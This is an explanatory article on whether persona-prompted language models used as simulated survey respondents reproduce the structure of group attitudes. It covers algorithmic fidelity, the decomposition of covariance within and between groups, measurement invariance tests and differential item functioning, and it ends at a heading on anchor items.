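# Do persona-prompted language models reproduce the structure of group attitudes?

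## Simulated survey respondents and what it means to match a group

Persona prompting means instructing a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next) to answer questions as a person with given attributes. These attributes, such as age, sex, education, party and country, usually come from a survey. A typical prompt might read: "You are a 58-year-old married woman from Ohio. You finished high school, you are a Republican, and you follow politics now and then. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), how far do you agree that the government should reduce income differences? Reply with one number." The model's reply is one simulated answer, and one persona's answers to a whole questionnaire make a simulated respondent. A few thousand simulated respondents, with attributes copied from the people in a real survey, make a simulated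 sample, often called a "silicon sample" in the literature.

Simulated respondents appeal mainly because they save time and money. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, estimate that a simulated study takes a few days, compared with months of fieldwork. The polling company Gallup has begun trials with personas based on in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, which gives them far more detail than the prompt above. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, hope to use them to pre-test questions, try out new concepts before paying for a full study, and model people whom interviewers struggle to reach. Gallup keeps the simulated answers out of its published population estimates. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts several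 fashionable start-ups and hundreds of papers in the field, but writes that he is still confused about why anyone thinks it is a good idea.

How accurate a simulation must be depends on its use. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company in the field, distinguish exploratory use (generating hypotheses, checking wording), substitutive use (standing in for a human sample when a researcher compares groups or conditions) and predictive use (forecasting how a population will respond to a policy or product). They complain that people often cite evidence for exploratory use to support predictive use. A simulation used to check question wording can be useful despite considerable error. But a researcher who wants to know whether distrust of government goes with opposition to vaccines among young men can't learn this from the average answer to each question. The simulated young men's answers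 to the two questions must correlate about as strongly as real young men's do.

### Algorithmic fidelity

The standard defence of the method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (preprint 2022, journal article 2023), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues studied GPT-3. They argued that a language model contains many social biases, each belonging to some part of the population that wrote its training text, and that the right description of a speaker selects among them. Most critics had treated bias as one property of the whole model. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the links a model has learned between people's ideas, attitudes and social background reproduce those found in particular human groups.

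They set out four criteria for it:

- The "social science Turing test": readers cannot tell generated responses from human ones.
- Backward continuity: the responses fit the description in the prompt well enough that a reader could infer key parts of it.
- Forward continuity: the responses follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: the responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour that comparable human data would show.

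The founding paper's criteria already required more than correct averages. However, the paper set no numerical threshold for any of them and let the choice of statistic depend on the data and the discipline.

Let V be a vote and B a backstory, meaning a description of a person. A language model implicitly holds a joint distribution P(V, B) = P(V | B) P(B). Its P(B) is badly skewed because the people who write on the internet don't represent the electorate. Argyle and colleagues therefore replaced P(B) with backstories from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey with a representative sample, and used the model only for P(V | B). Their sampling method depends on the model having that conditional distribution right.

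GPT-3's simulated votes mostly matched those of survey respondents. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among respondents, and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%. Across all respondents in 2016, simulated and real votes had a tetrachoric correlation of 0.92 (an estimate of how strongly two underlying tendencies are correlated when each is observed only as one of two choices). Among strong partisans the correlation was 0.99 or higher in every election, but among pure independents it was 0.31 in 2012, 0.41 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues fairly point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but the model still did best where the party label in the prompt nearly determines the vote.

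To test pattern correspondence, they put eleven of each 2016 survey respondent's real answers into the prompt, written as an interview, and had GPT-3 supply the twelfth. They then computed Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categorical variables that runs from 0 to 1, for each pair of items, once with only human answers and once with GPT-3's answer replacing one of the two. The average difference was only −0.026, and weak human associations stayed weak. This is evidence about relations between answers, but it has two limits. In the main analysis, one answer in every pair came from a real person, so the prompt supplied much of the structure. The comparison also pooled all respondents, which matters a great deal for what follows because it mixes associations between opinions within a group with differences between groups.

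GPT-3 was also a base model, trained only to predict text, unlike the chat models most people use now. The prompts were therefore unfinished first-person texts for it to complete ("Politically, I am a strong Republican..."). Chat models are trained further. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on example requests with good responses, so that it does what a prompt asks instead of just continuing the text. In preference tuning, they train it toward responses that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second model that scores responses, usually fitted to human judgments) rates highly. Common methods for this are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Neither stage is designed to make the model portray a population accurately, and a result for a base model may not hold for a tuned one.

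### Mean, spread, covariance, individual

"Matching a group" can mean at least four things. We can think of a survey as a spreadsheet with one row per person and one column per question, and imagine that someone tampers with it.

Simulated survey answers can match a group on some measures and miss it on others, as four separate changes to a real dataset show. Adding half a point to every answer to one question makes that question's mean wrong in every group but leaves its correlations with the other questions unchanged. Moving every answer halfway toward the group's average preserves each group's mean but shrinks its spread. Shuffling the answers to each question separately within a group preserves the marginal distributions (how the answers to each question spread over the options, ignoring all other questions) but removes the covariance between questions, because a person's answer to one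 question no longer relates to their answers to the others. Giving each person another group member's full set of answers preserves the mean, spread and covariance but gets every individual's answers wrong.

The group mean is the easiest property to match, but models may fail to match even that. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Models do worse on the spread of answers. Kutzner and colleagues judge that models have failed more consistently on spread than on any other property, with answers bunched near the middle and too few in the tails.

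Covariance between items has had less attention, and a simulation can match the distribution of each item without reproducing the covariance. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, show this with a control that uses no language model. They built a fake population by drawing each item of a personality inventory separately from its distribution of human answers, much like the column shuffle above but across the whole sample. The fake population closely resembled the real one on each item, but its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.170 on average. A second control, built to approximate the relations between items as well, was off by 0.040. Some recent work therefore measures the two properties separately. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) defines marginal fidelity by the distance between the human and simulated distributions of a single variable,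 and association fidelity by comparing the two matrices of rank correlations.

The most demanding goal is to match individuals, which is what digital twins are built to do. A digital twin, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes it, combines a language model with rich information about one person in order to mimic that person's behaviour. The best-known attempt built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes. The accuracy is relative because people do not always answer the same question the same way, so the benchmark was how well the same participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Demographic personas are meant for a less demanding goal. Argyle and colleagues explicitly did not evaluate the match for individuals, and there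 is no reason to hold a prompt with six attributes to that standard, since thousands of real people share those attributes and disagree with one another. A simulated sample can fairly be expected to reproduce the pattern of that disagreement.

### How loosely real opinions hang together

In his classic work *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) argued that such disagreement among real people is less orderly than anyone who follows politics would expect. He used the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts their others. For example, one might guess that someone who opposes expanding Social Security also opposes steeply progressive taxes and federal aid to schools. Converse asked how often such guesses are correct.

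Philip Converse compared 1958 candidates for the US Congress with a cross-section of the national electorate that year, using largely comparable questions about domestic and foreign policy. For each pair of issues, he computed an association coefficient, with 0 meaning no relation. The average coefficient between two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. It was 0.37 and 0.23 between two foreign issues, and 0.25 and 0.11 between a domestic and a foreign issue. The association between party preference and issue positions was 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public. The public's opinions within a domain were slightly less closely associated than the candidates' opinions across domains.

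Some of the public's opinions were even related in an unexpected direction. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active role for the country abroad, as newspaper readers of the time would have expected. Among the public, people who favoured one were less likely to favour the other. Citizens who wanted more welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on cutting taxes.

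Converse attributed much of the difference to information. A small number of people work out which positions belong together, and the positions then spread as packages. People who pay attention learn "what goes with what", but many others never do. The thesis has been controversial, but Coppock and Green (2022) describe it as still at the forefront of public opinion research half a century later. They also keep Converse's distinction between two kinds of constraint. Static constraint is the predictability just described. Dynamic constraint means that a change in one attitude causes a change in another, and they found it lacking even in their elite sample. A single simulated survey can measure only static constraint.

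People who know which political opinions usually go together write a disproportionate share of political text, so a model that learns from text could easily simulate a public whose opinions are as tightly organized as those of congressional candidates. This is a conjecture that needs testing, but it means coherence alone is not a reason to trust simulated answers. Kutzner and colleagues also say that a structure cleaner than the human one should count as a failure.

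### Splitting covariance within and between groups

Two opinions can be correlated in a population for quite different reasons. Suppose the items are support for higher taxes and support for public health care, and the groups are two parties. The answers may go together because one party scores high on both and the other low on both. They may also go together because, inside each party, members who are unusually keen on taxes for that party are unusually keen on public health care too. The law of total covariance separates the two. For items X and Y and group membership G,

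$$\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{cov}(X,Y\mid G)]+\operatorname{cov}(\operatorname{E}[X\mid G],\,\operatorname{E}[Y\mid G])$$

The total covariance equals the average covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group means. This is because each person's answer is the group's mean plus a personal departure from it. The departures average to zero within every group, so they cannot covary with the group means, and only these two terms remain. Replacing Y with X in the formula splits the variance of X in the same way.

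Suppose two groups of equal size have means of +0.3 and −0.3 on both items. The covariance of the group means is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Among the humans, each item has a variance of 1 within each group, and the two items have a within-group covariance of 0.2. In the pooled sample, the total covariance is 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29 and the total variance of each item is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, so the correlation is 0.29 / 1.09, or about 0.27.

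A model gets both group means exactly right, but its personas cluster tightly around them, with a within-group variance of 0.2 and a within-group covariance of zero. Its total covariance is 0.09 and its total variance is 0.29, which gives a pooled correlation of 0.31. With 1,000 respondents on each side, the gap between 0.27 and 0.31 is about as large as its standard error. A researcher who checked only the means and the pooled correlation would miss that, within either group, a persona's view on taxes does not help predict its view on health care. The model lost more than two thirds of the covariance, but the correlation changed little because the variance shrank in nearly the same proportion.

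Checking the spread of responses would expose this model because its variance is too small. A model that fails slightly differently would pass that check as well. Its group means are pushed out to ±0.54 and its within-group variance is 0.8, but it still has no covariance within the groups.

| | Group means | Variance within groups | Covariance within groups | Total variance | Pooled correlation |
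|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | ±0.30 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| Model with right means, too little spread | ±0.30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Model with exaggerated means | ±0.54 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.27 |

The overall mean, overall variance and pooled correlation now all match the human data, but the correlation comes entirely from exaggerated differences between the groups. This case is plausible, since Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

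Both models would mislead anyone who used them to study opinion inside a party, and the errors might not show up in either a table of averages or a pooled correlation matrix. Psychologists and survey researchers have long faced a related problem with human groups. They use tests of measurement invariance to check whether a set of questions relates to an underlying trait in the same way in each group. Would a persona-prompted sample pass such a test against the people it is supposed to represent?

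## How measurement invariance tests compare human and simulated respondents

Survey researchers often ask several questions about one subject to measure a latent trait, which is something they can't observe directly, such as trust in government. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of attitudes toward immigration, with three statements about whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them when they arrive and encourage them to come. Researchers could test these statements for invariance between Germans and Americans, or between real people and the personas built to imitate them.

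### From a trait to a covariance matrix

The standard test assumes that each answer depends on the trait in a straight line. For person i and item j,

$$y_{ij}=\nu_j+\lambda_j\,\eta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

This is an ordinary regression in which the predictor η, the person's level of the trait, is not observed. The intercept ν is the expected answer when η is zero, and the loading λ is how much the expected answer rises for each one-unit increase in η. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a careless click or a strong opinion about that one question.

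Researchers can still estimate the loadings, because the equation has consequences for things they do see. If the errors are unrelated to the trait and to one another, then

$$\operatorname{cov}(y_j,y_k)=\lambda_j\lambda_k\psi,\qquad \operatorname{var}(y_j)=\lambda_j^2\psi+\theta_j,\qquad \operatorname{E}[y_j]=\nu_j+\lambda_j\alpha$$

where ψ is the variance of the trait, α is its mean and θ is the variance of the item's error. Two items covary only because both depend on the trait, so their covariance is the product of their loadings times the trait's variance. Software searches for the loadings whose implied covariances come closest to the observed ones. The trait has no natural unit, so the researcher has to pick one, for instance by setting its variance to 1 in one of the groups.

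*Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) uses the psychometrician William Meredith's formal definition of invariance. A scale is invariant if, once we know a person's trait level (η), learning their group (g) does not change our prediction of their answer (y): F(y | η, g) = F(y | η). The groups may still differ in the trait itself, so Republicans can be far more conservative than Democrats on an invariant scale of conservatism.

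### Configural, metric, scalar and residual invariance

The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers decide in advance which items belong to which trait, fit the factor model to all the groups at once, and then force more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. If the fit gets much worse at some step, the parameters they made equal at that step probably differ between groups.

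The first test, configural invariance, requires the same items to load on the same traits in every group, but it does not require any parameters to be equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues add that the standardised loadings should be above roughly 0.3 or 0.4. Passing this test is not enough to justify comparing scores across groups.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary mathematics item that has an intercept of zero for both American and Japanese pupils, but a loading of 1.0 for the Americans and 0.5 for the Japanese. An item score of 2 corresponds to a trait level of 2 for an American pupil and 4 for a Japanese pupil, because a one-unit increase in the trait raises the Japanese pupil's score by only half as much. Once the loadings are equal, researchers can compare how the trait covaries with age or another trait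 in each group.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which makes it possible to compare trait means. Residual (or strict) invariance adds equal error variances. Wu and colleagues consider this step necessary, while many others see unequal errors as only a difference in reliability. According to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, most studies omit it because it does not affect the interpretation of differences in trait means. It deserves more attention than usual when respondents are simulated, because error variances far below the human ones would mean that a persona's trait level determines its answers more closely than a person's does.

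Researchers decide by convention how much worse the fit may get. The traditional criterion is the chi-square statistic, which equals (N − 1) times the remaining discrepancy between the observed and the implied covariances. Because it grows with the sample size N, trivial differences become significant in large samples. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) proposed using the comparative fit index (CFI) instead. This index runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much better the factor model fits than a model in which all items are unrelated. Under their rule, which Wu and colleagues adopt, a drop in the CFI of more than 0.01 after a set of constraints is added counts as evidence against invariance.

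The choice of criterion can change the result of an invariance test. Wu and colleagues compared eighth-grade mathematics scores from seven countries in all 21 pairs. Every pair passed the configural step, 19 passed the metric step and 7 passed the scalar step under the CFI rule. Under the chi-square difference criterion, 19 of the 21 pairs would have failed at the metric step.

The 0.01 rule is a rule of thumb. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a much stricter cutoff of 0.002 worked well on artificial data known to violate invariance. Khademi, Wells and Oliveri (2021), in *Examining Appropriacy of CFI/TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-group CFA Test*, warn that 0.01 may not suit items with two answer options, other estimation methods or other sample sizes. Many researchers also check the root mean square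 error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, and accept a rise of up to 0.015.

Survey answers are also rarely continuous. A choice between "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" is ordinal, and treating the options as 1, 2 and 3 can distort the correlations, especially if most people choose the same one. To address this, researchers commonly assume a continuous leaning behind each answer, with thresholds at which a respondent moves from one option to the next. A polychoric correlation is the estimated correlation between two such leanings. (The tetrachoric correlation that Argyle and colleagues computed for votes is the special case with two options.) The factor model then describes the leanings, and the scalar step equates thresholds instead of intercepts. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* applies the test in this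 form, with the RMSEA criterion just mentioned.

### A worked example

Suppose three standardised items measure trust in government, and the trait has a variance of 1 among both people and personas. The loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among the people, and 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4 in the simulated sample. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives the covariances:

| Item pair | People | Simulated sample | Ratio |
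|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The average correlation between items is 0.49 among the people and 0.55 among the personas. Cronbach's alpha, the most common index of how closely a set of items is related, is 0.74 for the people and 0.79 for the personas. Both measures slightly favor the simulated sample, even though its first two items are nearly duplicates and its third is only weakly related to them.

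Metric invariance fails because the ratios in the table run from 0.79 to 1.61. If the personas differed from people only in how much trust varies among them, all three covariances would be multiplied by the same number, since each contains the trait's variance once. The configural step can't detect the problem here because three loadings are enough to reproduce the three items' covariances exactly. A researcher needs at least four items per trait, or several traits at once, before a configural pass means much.

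If every simulated covariance had been half the human one, the metric test would have passed, with a trait variance of 0.5 among the personas. A simulated sample can therefore be metrically invariant even when trust varies far too little within it. Wu and colleagues write that invariance does not require the traits' means, variances and covariances to be equal across groups, but that equality in these may suggest that the groups belong to the same population. The makers of a simulated sample hope that it matches the human population in this way, so they should test those quantities as well.

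Suppose a second simulated sample has the human loadings and the human trait mean, but the intercept of its third item is 0.6 higher. This could happen if a language model readily agrees with one politely worded statement whatever the persona. The average of the three items rises by 0.2. Since the average loading is 0.7, a researcher who attributes the whole difference to trust will conclude that the personas trust the government more than people do, by 0.2 / 0.7 or about 0.29 standard deviations. The covariances still match the human ones, so comparing correlation matrices would not reveal the error.

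The same shift can also hide an error. If the personas' trust is 0.29 standard deviations too low, the scale average matches the human average exactly, even though the first two items are too low and the third is too high. The scalar test would detect the problem in both cases because the third item is out of line with the others. It can't detect a bias that raises every item in proportion to its loading, because that looks the same as a higher trait mean. When the scalar test fails, researchers still need tests for differential item functioning to find the item responsible.

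### Two meanings of "group"

In an ordinary invariance study, the groups are countries, sexes or age bands. A simulated sample adds a second way to divide respondents, by source: human or language model. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) includes both kinds of test, one between real and simulated respondents and one between men and women. Readers can easily mistake a result of one kind for the other. With two parties and two sources, there are five comparisons to choose from:

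| Comparison | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Human Democrats and human Republicans | The questions work alike for real members of both parties |
| Simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans | The questions work alike for both sets of personas |
| Human Democrats and simulated Democrats | The Democratic personas answer with the same measurement parameters as real Democrats |
| Human Republicans and simulated Republicans | The Republican personas answer with the same measurement parameters as real Republicans |
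| All humans and all personas | The pooled samples agree, though errors within and between parties may offset each other |

A researcher who wants to know whether the simulation is accurate needs the tests in the third and fourth rows, because simulated parties can pass the test in the second row and still be inaccurate. If personas of both parties answer with loadings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4, the simulated parties are perfectly invariant, but neither matches the human respondents. This is quite likely to happen because one language model generates all the answers. Any response bias it has, such as avoiding the ends of the scale, will tend to affect all its personas alike and so cancel out when we compare them with one another.

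Invariance across personas can even be a sign of failure. An item about federal power might have a loading of 0.7 among real Democrats and 0.3 among real Republicans, perhaps because the two parties read the question differently. An accurate simulation would reproduce both loadings and therefore fail the invariance test between its simulated parties. A simulation that used 0.5 for both would pass the test but misrepresent both parties. So the first row of the table is also needed to establish how much invariance there is to reproduce.

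Psychometricians treat a translated questionnaire as a new instrument and test it for invariance before comparing scores. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents to a Lithuanian survey, argues that translation is a double problem for simulated respondents, because the model learned mostly from English text and then answers in Lithuanian.

### Difficulties peculiar to language models

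A researcher can generate almost any number of simulated respondents, and the chi-square result depends on that number. Suppose two persona groups differ slightly, so that constraining their loadings to be equal worsens the fit function by 0.01 and adds five degrees of freedom. The chi-square difference must exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5% level. It is about 5 with 500 simulated respondents and about 20 with 2,000, so the test rejects equal loadings only in the larger sample, even though the personas are the same.

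Adding simulated respondents makes a measurement invariance test more sensitive only up to a point, because uncertainty in the human data limits what the test can detect. If the simulated sample is small, the two groups can pass the test because it lacks the power to detect a difference. Reporting the loadings and intercepts, with their differences from the human values, is therefore more informative than reporting only whether a test was significant. Running the same persona ten times also doesn't produce ten independent respondents, and the standard formulas assume independence.

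The opposite problem is a lack of variation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire without any persona. Most items drew the same answer every time, even when the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They could not run a factor analysis on these data. If an item has zero variance, its correlations with other items are undefined, because computing them would mean dividing by zero. The item also adds a row of zeros to the covariance matrix, so the matrix cannot be inverted, as the usual estimation method requires.

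Researchers can drop the constant items. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) dropped 18 of 60 items in a later analysis of 100 runs of GPT-4. This makes the calculation possible, but it removes the items on which the simulated answers are least like human ones. Researchers who report good fit for the remaining items should therefore say how many they dropped. Ordinal methods have a related problem. If no persona chooses "strongly disagree", the threshold for that option cannot be estimated in the simulated sample, and researchers have to merge response options before equating thresholds.

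How the questions reach the model matters even more. A person who answers twenty questions brings the same memories and temperament to all of them. If a researcher sends each question to a language model in a separate call, the answers have nothing in common except the prompt. Let B be the complete persona. With the usual independent sampling, cov(X, Y | B) = 0, and the formula that splits covariance within and between groups reduces to

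$$\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)=\operatorname{cov}(\operatorname{E}[X\mid B],\,\operatorname{E}[Y\mid B])$$

When each item is asked in a separate call and the prompt gives six attributes, all the covariance between two items comes from differences between personas in their expected answers. Two simulated respondents with identical attributes have the same trait level, and any difference between their answers is error. Among real people who share those attributes, those who give an unusually trusting answer to one question tend to give trusting answers to others. The simulation cannot reproduce this correlation, however good the model is.

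Researchers can instead put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, so that each answer can depend on the earlier ones. Personas with the same description can then develop individual differences. This procedure can also produce correlations that violate the assumption that the errors of different items are unrelated, for example if the model repeats its last answer. In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues used both procedures with personas. They also tried fixing the first answer and letting the model continue without a persona. Correlations are hard to interpret when a study doesn't report which procedure it used.

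Finally, researchers may have to stop before comparing the groups. Sühr and colleagues planned to follow the usual sequence of steps, but no personality model fitted the simulated answers acceptably, so they did not go on to a multi-group test. There is little point in comparing two groups' loadings on a factor that one of them doesn't have. This is a failure at the configural level, which is different from finding the same factors with unequal loadings.

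### Human groups fail these tests too

Real people often don't answer invariantly, so it may seem unfair to demand invariance of personas. For *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) reviewed 426 psychology articles with open data and found 929 comparisons of scale scores between groups, conditions or time points. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of these comparisons. Maassen and colleagues ran 174 new tests where the data allowed. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, and 58% failed completely.

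Researchers have long argued about what such failures mean in the World Values Survey, which covers around a hundred countries. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested its main value scales across cultural zones and found that they were mostly comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, then examined one of these scales more fully, using an estimator suited to ordinal items. The index combines twelve items on personal autonomy, reproductive choice, gender equality and the people's voice in politics. It failed even the configural step across ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, non-significant or below 0.3. Only the part about the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality was comparable across countries, under a method that tolerates small differences between them.

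Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who developed these scales, disputed that the failures matter. Sokolov reports their reply that the index describes societies, not individual personalities, and that its components define it as ingredients define a recipe, so they need not correlate within a country. Their strongest evidence was that, across some 100 countries, their value measures accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published on his own website as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that methodologists discard constructs with strong external links because the items lack internal coherence.

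Sokolov disagreed because, in Welzel and Inglehart's own theory, values change politics through what individuals do, so individual values have to be measurable. Aggregation also removes only the errors that differ from person to person. A bad translation or a national habit of choosing extreme answers shifts a whole country's answers and can inflate the correlations between country averages. When Sokolov adjusted for measurement error in the reproductive choice items, their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country weakened modestly, from −0.499 to −0.443.

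Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argued that much non-invariance arises because answer scales have endpoints. If nearly everyone in a country picks the lowest option on an item, that item has little variation to share with other items, however people understand the question. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that factor methods for ordinal items are designed to handle this, and that checking a scale against outside variables assumes that its scores are comparable. A rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), restated the 2021 argument with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration.

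The point about the ends of the scale also applies to simulated samples, whose answers often bunch on one or two options. Ordinal methods help as long as some personas choose the other options, and reports of a failed test should show the distribution of answers to each item. The defence based on country averages is much less useful here. It might justify a simulation that only predicts how countries rank, but it can't justify using simulated individuals to study how opinions go together within a country, since Welzel and Inglehart concede that their items cohere weakly there.

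Failing invariance between human and simulated respondents differs from failing it between countries. Danes and Egyptians belong to different populations and may read a question differently, but simulated Danes are supposed to stand in for real Danes. The natural human baseline is therefore a second sample of Danes, or one half of the original sample tested against the other half. Those two samples should be invariant apart from sampling error, and the simulated sample has to come close to that. Failures between human groups still help in judging how large a failure is. If the loadings differ more between real and simulated Danes than between Danes and Egyptians, the simulation has a serious problem.

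The human baseline matters for absolute fit as well. In the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, human answers also missed the conventional fit criteria when each personality trait was modeled as a single factor. If a language model's answers miss them by the same margin, that isn't evidence of a defect particular to the model.

### Do human questionnaires suit AI at all?

A more radical objection is that nobody should give these questionnaires to language models at all. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They argue that a psychological test is calibrated on a particular human population, and that when someone gives it to an AI system, the items may relate to the trait differently than they do in people, or the trait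 may not exist in the system.

They illustrate this with the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which belongs to the trait of open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a human sample of 470 and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in the human answers and 6% in GPT-4's. The item may measure something else in GPT-4, or GPT-4's answers may not follow the human trait model at all. They conclude that in either case the item cannot be used to measure a language model's personality.

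This is a convincing argument against giving ChatGPT a personality score, but researchers who simulate personas make a different claim. When they prompt a model to answer as 2,000 Americans, they claim that the answers have the same distribution as those of 2,000 real Americans. They needn't believe that the model itself is open-minded or trusts any government. The latent trait summarizes how those people's answers covary, so comparing loadings between people and personas tests the claim directly. The GPT-4 example also used repeated runs without personas, so it provides little evidence about how well a varied set of personas would do, although Sühr and colleagues add that their persona experiments did not find invariance either.

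Part of the objection is still valid. Until researchers show that the measurement model holds in the simulated sample, a simulated trust score is only an average of numbers, and they cannot assume it measures trust. The position paper is also right that researchers must decide whether a language model counts as one individual or as a population, and should not do so ad hoc. In persona simulation, the respondent is the persona, and the population is the set of people whose attributes went into the prompts. If a study instead treats repeated runs of one prompt as respondents, it measures how much the model's answers vary between runs, not how much people differ.

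## Testing single items for group bias: differential item functioning

A scalar invariance test can fail because of one item or many. To find the items responsible, researchers test for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when people with the same level of the latent trait answer it differently depending on their group.

### Comparing people with the same trait level

Differential item functioning comes from educational testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) quotes Scheuneman's 1979 definition, under which an item is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, regardless of group. In an attitude survey, a trait such as conservatism replaces ability, and agreement with the item replaces the correct answer.

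Groups can differ in their average answers to an item without DIF. Women may support stricter gun laws more than men do only because women are less conservative. In that case, equally conservative women and men will give the same answers, and the item is not biased. Psychometricians call a real group difference in the trait "impact", and the course slides *Part 2* describe the goal of DIF analysis as detecting biased items without making assumptions about impact. Many results on personas concern only averages. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, changing a persona's job role moved its answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 that separated the real groups. The role could be changing the trait, the answers to particular items, or both.

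Logistic regression can separate the two. It predicts the logit of a probability p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% has a logit of 0 and a probability of 73% has a logit of 1. For an item with ordered answer options,

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y\ge k)=\alpha_k+\beta\,\theta+\gamma\,G+\kappa\,\theta G$$

where Y is the answer, θ is the person's trait level, G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and each option k above the lowest has its own constant α. If γ and κ are both zero, the item has no DIF. If only γ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning that women's logits are higher or lower than men's by the same amount at every trait level. If κ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform: the gap grows, shrinks or even reverses as the trait increases.

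Researchers fit the model with the trait alone, then add the group, then the product of the two, and check whether each addition improves the fit. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They also required the two group terms to raise a measure of explained variation by at least 0.035, so that a trivial difference would not count just because it was statistically significant. As a stand-in for θ they used the rest score, the sum of a respondent's scores on all the other items, so that the item under test could not influence the match.

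Item response theory replaces the sum score with a model that estimates the trait and the item parameters together. A common version for ordered answers is the graded response model,

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y\ge k)=a_g(\theta-b_{kg})$$

The discrimination a describes how sharply answers change with the trait, and the difficulty b is the trait level at which a person has a 50% chance of choosing option k or higher. The subscript g indicates that both can differ between groups. A difference in b alone produces uniform DIF, and a difference in a produces non-uniform DIF, so b is roughly analogous to the intercept in a factor model and a to the loading. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes the usual test, which compares the likelihood of a model whose parameters are equal across groups, L_c, with that of a model whose parameters can vary, L_v. The statistic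 is G² = 2 ln(L_v / L_c). Alternatively, researchers can estimate the parameters separately in each group and compare them with Lord's chi-square test. With this test, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) found three items with moderate DIF by race, none of them statistically significant, which is a good reason to report size and significance separately.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is older and needs no regression. Researchers sort respondents into bands by total score and, for a yes-or-no item, count the women who agree (A) and disagree (B) and the men who agree (C) and disagree (D) in each band of N people. They then combine the bands into one odds ratio:

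$$\hat\alpha_{MH}=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

A ratio of 1 means no DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues follow guidelines from the Educational Testing Service, an American test maker. Under these guidelines, DIF is negligible if the absolute value of the ratio's natural logarithm is below ln 1.5 (0.41) and large if it is at least ln 2 (0.69).

### Anchor items

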